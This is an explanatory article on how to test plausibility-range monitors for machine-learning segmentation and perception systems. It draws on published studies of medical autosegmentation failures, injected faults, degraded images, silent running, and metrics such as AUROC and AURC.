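Real failures often follow patterns that are hard to guess in advance. In *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared automatic outlines of abdominal organs in 111 patients with the hospital's own outlines, then looked for the causes of the worst mismatches. For Radformation's program, 21 of 25 poor stomach outlines came from scans with barium, a contrast agent, and all 21 left out part of the stomach. Twelve of its 13 poor liver outlines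 included part of a neighbouring organ, mostly the heart or stomach. For MIM's program, 25 of 26 poor kidney outlines were in fragments, all on scans with injected contrast. A volume check might catch some of the stomach and liver errors, but the kidney errors need a check that counts disconnected parts.

The labels need checking too. Nineteen of Radformation's 25 poor kidney outlines involved the renal pelvis, the funnel that collects urine. The program followed a published guideline consistently, but the hospital's outlines left out the renal pelvis in some patients. A monitor that passed those 19 outlines and flagged the other six would have a sensitivity of 24% by the original labels, but 100% if only those six were real failures.

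Fan and colleagues also defined a poor outline relative to each program's usual accuracy. The worst liver outline from Siemens had a Dice score of 0.894, not far below Radformation's median of 0.919. That definition is suitable for studying what causes poor outlines, but a monitor test should use a fixed accuracy limit based on how the outlines will be used.

Disagreement between models can help reviewers find candidate failures. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) ran six segmentation models on 18 chest CT series from four patients. For each structure, the researchers compared each model's outline with the region that all six models had outlined, and inspected structures for which the overlap or volume agreement was below 90%. This saves labour, but five of the six models had trained on the same public dataset and may share mistakes. Choosing cases by volume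 also favours the failures that a volume check catches, so the test would overstate that check's sensitivity. Developers therefore still need to review a random sample of cases.

### How little a few failures prove

In Yamamoto's CT study, the mass check caught the only clear failure identified, a sensitivity of one out of one. The exact 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from 2.5% to 100%, because even a monitor that catches only 2.5% of failures has a 2.5% chance of catching a single one. If a monitor catches all *n* failures in a test, the lower limit of the interval is 0.025^(1/*n*).

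| Failures in the test | 95% interval if the monitor catches all | 95% interval if it catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48–100% | 28–99% |
| 10 | 69–100% | 44–97% |
| 30 | 88–100% | 61–92% |
| 100 | 96–100% | 71–87% |

These intervals assume independent failures, so repeated frames of one misjudged pedestrian should count as one.

### Injected faults

Developers who can't collect enough real failures can plant faults in correct outputs. They can cut a piece off an outline, shift the outline, swap two labels or enter the wrong slice spacing. They then know what is wrong in each case and can make as many cases as they like. These tests are also good at finding software errors, such as a check that silently skips an empty mask or a patient with no recorded age.

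A monitor's sensitivity to injected faults depends on how large the developers make the faults. With the assumed liver volumes (mean 1,500 ml, standard deviation 300 ml), a 95% band flags 17% of outlines that are missing 300 ml, 52% of those missing 600 ml and 85% of those missing 900 ml. A developer could therefore report almost any sensitivity by choosing how much volume to remove. A curve of sensitivity against missing volume is more useful than a single figure because readers can look up the fault size that matters to them.

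Injected faults are usually easier to catch than natural ones because people tend to invent the kinds of faults their checks look for. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a test on software agents, programs in which a language model uses other software as tools. The faults came from real incidents, and whoever wrote them did not know how the checks were defined. The checks caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values (83%), but only 6 of 27 that corrupted plausible text (22%). At those rates, the measured sensitivity would be 77% with nine structured-value faults for every text fault, and 28% with the ratio reversed. Perception developers can take the same precaution by asking someone who has not seen the bands to write the faults from incident reports.

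Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, give two reasons against testing monitors on artificially corrupted outlines. Such outlines can't be used to test monitors that depend on the segmentation model itself, and they may emphasise failures that would never occur in practice. The first reason doesn't apply to a plausibility-range monitor, which needs only the model's output, but the second does.

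Developers can make the test fairer by including faults that they expect their check to miss. *Informing selection of performance metrics for medical image segmentation evaluation* (2022) used ten simulated annotators, each of which produced a faulty outline of the tumour in 230 patients. Some changed the contour or moved its centre without changing its size. A volume check would flag those outlines no more often than correct ones.

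### Deliberately degraded inputs

Developers can blur or darken the image and let the system make its own mistake, instead of editing the output. Zenk and colleagues accept realistic altered images for this reason, and one of their tests includes 313 brain-tumour images along with four altered versions of each. To test a plausibility-range monitor, developers would take scans whose correct outlines they know, degrade them in steps, and count how many of the resulting failures fall outside the band.

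Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, went further and used degraded images to train a monitor. The monitored system was a network that reads German speed signs, with an accuracy of 98% on clear images. They proceeded as follows:

1. They chose haze and blur as the conditions most likely to cause trouble and wrote functions to simulate them.
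2. They applied every combination of five haze levels and five blur levels to 4,110 images, which gave 25 datasets and 102,750 images. After looking at the results, they reduced the strongest levels to keep the images realistic.
3. They measured the network's accuracy on each dataset.
4. They labelled each dataset by that accuracy: normal operation from 70%, limited speed from 40% to 70%, and a controlled stop below 40%.
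5. They mixed the images and divided them into training and test data.
6. They trained a second network to recognise the label from the image alone.
7. They tested this second network on images degraded in the same way.

Fifteen datasets fell into the normal class, seven into the middle one and three into the lowest. The monitor chose the right class for 92% of images, while always choosing "normal" would have been right for 60%. The test was easier because training and test images had the same haze and blur settings, and different versions of the same photograph could appear in both sets. The result therefore doesn't show how well the monitor would work in real fog.

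The labels also describe whole datasets instead of single images. If the network reads 75% of the signs in a dataset correctly, the monitor is scored as fully correct for classifying every image as normal, including the quarter that the network misread. The monitor can detect poor conditions, and this is useful for limiting a car's speed, but it doesn't identify wrong outputs. Vardal and colleagues call these experiments initial and plan to study more realistic disturbances, since real ones are rarely uniform across an image.

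*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how segmentation models perform on artificially corrupted and naturally degraded images. Average performance on the two was highly correlated, although the artificial corruptions missed some real effects. This supports using artificial corruptions to identify fragile models. It is weaker support for using them to test how well a range check detects failures, because two conditions can lower accuracy equally while one makes outlines collapse and the other puts outlines of normal size in the wrong place, which a check on size would miss.

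### Silent running beside the system

In silent running, the monitor checks every output in real use, but nobody acts on its flags. Developers learn how much work the flags would create, whether the monitor keeps up with the system, and whether it receives data such as patients' ages in the right form. Flag rates from prepared data can be misleading. The checks in *Outcome Monitors* fired on 1.39% of responses in artificial fault-free workflows but on 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools. Nobody judged every flag on the recorded responses, so the false-alarm rate and precision there are unknown.

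The trial has to be long enough to check the expected flag rate. A hospital that outlines 200 livers a day collects 6,000 outlines in a month, which is enough to check a flag rate of 5%. But if the monitor should flag only 0.1% of outlines, the hospital can expect six flags, and six flags are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.04% to 0.22%.

Measuring sensitivity during silent running requires people to label some of the outputs that the monitor passed, as well as those it flagged. Suppose the monitor flags 200 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 70 of these are real failures. They also label a random 500 of the 9,800 unflagged outputs and find two failures. This suggests about 39 missed failures in total, for an estimated sensitivity of 70/109, or 64%. But two failures in 500 are compatible with anything from 5 to 141 missed failures, so the sensitivity could be as low as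 33% or as high as 94%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs, so labelling more of them would help narrow the range. Reviewers should not know which outputs the monitor flagged, since a flag may influence their judgment.

A silent monitor also cannot show what would happen if the system responded to its flags, but vehicle developers can study this in a simulator. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, recreated several realistic failures in a driving simulator running the Apollo self-driving software and concluded that their monitors could prevent accidents. Ferreira and colleagues describe experiments that run the same simulated drive with and without the monitor and count the critical misbehaviour it prevents. They also cite evidence that testing a perception component on its own gives more optimistic results than simulation and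 misses some safety violations that appear there.

### Three measures and what they hide

**Sensitivity at a fixed flag rate** is the easiest measure to relate to a real workload. The developers set the threshold so that the monitor flags as many outputs as reviewers can handle, such as 5%, and report the share of all failures that were flagged. They should choose the threshold on one set of data and measure sensitivity on another, because tuning the threshold on the test data makes the result look better than it is.

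**The area under the ROC curve**, or AUROC, summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a band, the score can be the distance from its centre.

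A high AUROC can hide poor performance at the thresholds people would use. Suppose a one-sided check is used to detect liver outlines that are missing 750 ml, or 2.5 standard deviations. Its AUROC is 0.96, but it catches 80% of these failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 57% at 1%, and only 28% at 0.1%.

AUROC also requires a quality cutoff between correct and failed outputs, so a segmentation that scores just below the cutoff is treated the same as one that misses the organ.

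**The risk-coverage curve** avoids that line. Each output has a *risk*, such as 1 minus its Dice score, and the monitor ranks the outputs from least to most suspicious. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that the system keeps, starting with the least suspicious, and the curve shows the average risk of the outputs kept at each coverage. The area under it, the AURC, is the average of these values:

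AURC = (1/*n*) Σₖ (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ)/*k*,

where *r*₁ is the risk of the least suspicious output and *k* runs from 1 to *n*. Lower is better. Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking gives the *excess AURC*, which is zero for a perfect monitor.

Zenk and colleagues illustrate the advantage with four outputs whose risks are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Their table gives the AURC for a perfect ranking and for two rankings with one mistake each.

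| Ranking | Average risk when keeping 1, 2, 3 and 4 outputs | AURC | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.10, 0.30, 0.43, 0.51 | 0.335 | 0 |
| First two swapped | 0.50, 0.30, 0.43, 0.51 | 0.435 | 0.100 |
| Last two swapped | 0.10, 0.30, 0.44, 0.51 | 0.336 | 0.002 |

The first mistake ranks a poor output as more trustworthy than a good one, while the second only swaps two outputs that are almost equally bad. The AURC therefore penalises the first about 60 times as heavily, whereas a rank correlation penalises both equally.

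The AURC also improves when the segmentation model improves, even if the monitor does not. Zenk and colleagues consider this an advantage because users care about the combined system, but a comparison between two monitors is fair only if both check the same model. The AURC also includes every level of coverage, so a hospital that can review only 5% of its scans should look at the part of the curve near 95% coverage.

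### A shape check tested at unfamiliar hospitals

In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) used excess AURC to test a shape score closely related to the plausibility-range monitor. They started with 14 measurements of an outline, such as its sphericity, flatness and largest diameter, and dropped those that barely varied, had very long tails or largely duplicated others. This left 6 measurements for the prostate and 11 for the hippocampus. The score, which needs no access to the segmentation model, is the outline's Mahalanobis distance from the outlines that experts drew at one reference site.

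For a second score, which also uses the image, Joham and colleagues coloured in the outlined area on each slice, passed the slice through DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, and kept the features from the parts that overlapped the outline. They again calculated a Mahalanobis distance from the reference site.

They tested both scores on MRI scans from other sites, where the segmentation model was much less accurate.

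| Organ | Site | Cases | Main feature | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | RUNMC (reference) | 30 | Surface coil | 0.93 |
| | HK | 12 | Endorectal coil | 0.89 |
| | UCL | 13 | No coil | 0.86 |
| | I2CVB | 19 | No coil | 0.68 |
| | BMC | 30 | Endorectal coil | 0.63 |
| | BIDMC | 12 | Endorectal coil | 0.18 |
| Hippocampus | DecathHip | 50 | Schizophrenia and healthy | 0.79 |
| | HarP | 270 | Alzheimer's disease and elderly | 0.55 |

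The prostate sites test a change of scanning protocol, and the hippocampus sites test a change of population, because the reference hippocampi came from healthy people. The model's mean Dice score on those reference hippocampi was 0.90.

Joham and colleagues compared their scores with two established methods. *Atlas-RCA* aligns each new scan with every reference scan, transfers the new outline onto the reference scans, and uses its best overlap with an expert's outline as the score. The alignment step, called registration, can fail without warning. The ensemble method measures how well the outlines from the five networks inside the segmentation model agree. Zenk and colleagues had found that this method performed best among those they compared, but it requires access to all five outlines.

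The next table gives the excess AURC multiplied by 100. Joham and colleagues calculated it separately for each site and averaged the results. A value of 2.8 means that, averaged over all coverages, the Dice score of the kept outlines was 0.028 lower than it would have been with a perfect ranking.

| Score | Prostate (95% interval) | Hippocampus (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Outline shape | 2.8 (1.3–4.3) | 2.6 (2.1–3.2) |
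| Image and outline | 3.0 (1.5–4.2) | 2.2 (1.7–2.6) |
| Registration (Atlas-RCA) | 2.2 (1.2–3.6) | 1.9 (1.3–2.5) |
| Ensemble agreement | 3.7 (1.4–5.7) | about 1.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, whole image | 5.6 (3.9–7.1) | 4.0 (3.4–4.6) |

The shape score did far better than the whole-image score on hippocampi, and probably on prostates too. Neither new score differed significantly from Atlas-RCA, but they may not be equally good, because the interval for the prostate difference allows the shape score to be 2.2 points worse. On hippocampi, the ensemble was clearly better than the shape score, by 1.1 points.

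This is encouraging for checks based on measurements of the output, especially as the reference population came from one site. But Joham and colleagues measured only how well the scores rank cases. They did not set a threshold, so the false-alarm rate at a new hospital is unknown. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, so a band based on healthy people might flag many accurate outlines even if the scores rank the worst ones correctly. Poor outlines were also very common at most of these sites, so testing there differs from testing at a hospital where 1% of outlines fail.

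The study covers two organs, with one segmentation model and one reference site for each. The reference cases were also the model's training data. Joham and colleagues did not test whether the results depend on that choice, but suggest trying a reference set from the hospital where the model is used.

### Why pooling sites can flatter a monitor

The ranking of methods changed when Joham and colleagues pooled all the sites in one test. Within sites, the shape score and the score based on image and outline were indistinguishable, but on the pooled prostate cases the shape score had an excess AURC of 1.4 and the other had 3.8 (lower is better). Another whole-image score, from earlier work, improved from 7.5 within sites to 5.5 when pooled because it partly separated easy sites from hard ones.

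In an invented example, hospitals A and B each supply 100 outlines, and 5 of A's and 60 of B's are failures. A useless monitor gives every outline from B the same high score and every outline from A the same low score. Within each hospital, it cannot distinguish failures from correct outlines, so its AUROC is 0.5. On the pooled data its AUROC is 0.81, because most failures come from B and most correct outlines come from A. The monitor could get this result by reading the scanner's name from the file.

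Large sites also dominate a pooled result. HarP supplied 270 of the 320 hippocampi, so a score could perform poorly on the other 50 without much effect on the pooled result.

Pooled results are still useful to a team that reviews scans from many hospitals, which should spend most of its time on the difficult sites. A hospital that wants to know which of its own outlines are wrong needs within-site results. Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both.

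### Volume compared with disagreement between models

In *IMPACT-SEG*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) tested a volume score on a much larger scale. Their software outlines 126 structures on CT, MRI and cone-beam CT, a type of scan often taken during radiotherapy. They looked for failures, defined as structures with a Dice score below 0.7, in CT and MRI collections that none of their networks had trained on. Between 10% and 23% of the structures failed, depending on the network and type of scan.

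The best signal was disagreement among five versions of the network, trained on different parts of the data, that voted on every voxel. A structure's score was the average share of versions that disagreed with the majority. This score had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. Reviewing the 20% of structures with the highest scores would include 75% of the failures for one network design and 81% for the other, compared with 20% for a random selection of the same size. A single network's uncertainty was less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.83.

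Predicted volume alone had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85 overall, but only 0.57 to 0.70 within groups of structures of similar size. Disagreement stayed at 0.89 to 0.95 within those groups. Small structures are harder to outline and the Dice score penalises small errors in them heavily, so the volume score had mainly separated small structures from large ones, the same effect as with pooled hospitals.

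These figures are of little use for judging acceptance bands because the volume score ranks smaller structures as riskier. It rates a correctly outlined rib as riskier than a liver outline with half the organ missing, and an outline that leaks into neighbouring structures as safer than a correct one. A two-sided band for each structure would flag volumes that are unusually small or large for that structure. Hémon and colleagues did not test one, so its sensitivity on their data is unknown.

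The disagreement score also fails when a design misses a structure completely, because without an outline there is no region in which to measure disagreement. One design missed 75 structures this way and the other missed 88. Hémon and colleagues left these cases, which make up 2 to 3% of all failures, out of the AUROC and reported them separately. A volume band would flag every one of them, provided the monitor had information on which structures should be visible in the scan.

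### What range checks cannot see

A size check does not detect errors in position. If a model outlines a roughly spherical 150 ml spleen with the right size and shape but 2 centimetres too far to one side, the volume is exactly right, but the Dice score is only 0.56. A position check catches this error only if the spleen's position normally varies between patients by much less than 2 centimetres.

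Mislabelled vertebrae are harder to detect. In the CT collection, Hémon and colleagues' two network designs numbered 87% and 92% of vertebrae correctly. In one chest scan, both designs outlined the ribs and vertebrae but labelled them one level off. Neighbouring vertebrae are similar in size, so a volume band would accept the wrong labels, and comparing the two designs would not have revealed the error either.

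A range check cannot catch objects that the detector misses, so the system needs a second sensor or another detector to find them.

A range check is not a defence against attacks, because an attacker may be able to manipulate the input to produce a wrong output while keeping the measurements within their normal ranges.

### What an assessor should ask to see

Vardal and colleagues tie their accuracy limits to the system's *safety case*, the documented argument that it is safe enough for its intended use. Anyone assessing a plausibility-range monitor as part of such an argument should ask for:

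- the definition of a failure, with evidence that reviewers apply it consistently and label outputs without seeing the flags
- the number of real failures in the test, with their causes and a confidence interval for sensitivity
- separate results for real failures, injected faults and degraded images, with sensitivity given for each size of injected fault
- proof that the developers fixed the band before they scored the test data
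- results for each site as well as for all sites together
- the flag rate and workload from silent running, including labels for a random sample of unflagged outputs
- a list of the failures that the monitor cannot detect, and the other check or procedure that covers each one
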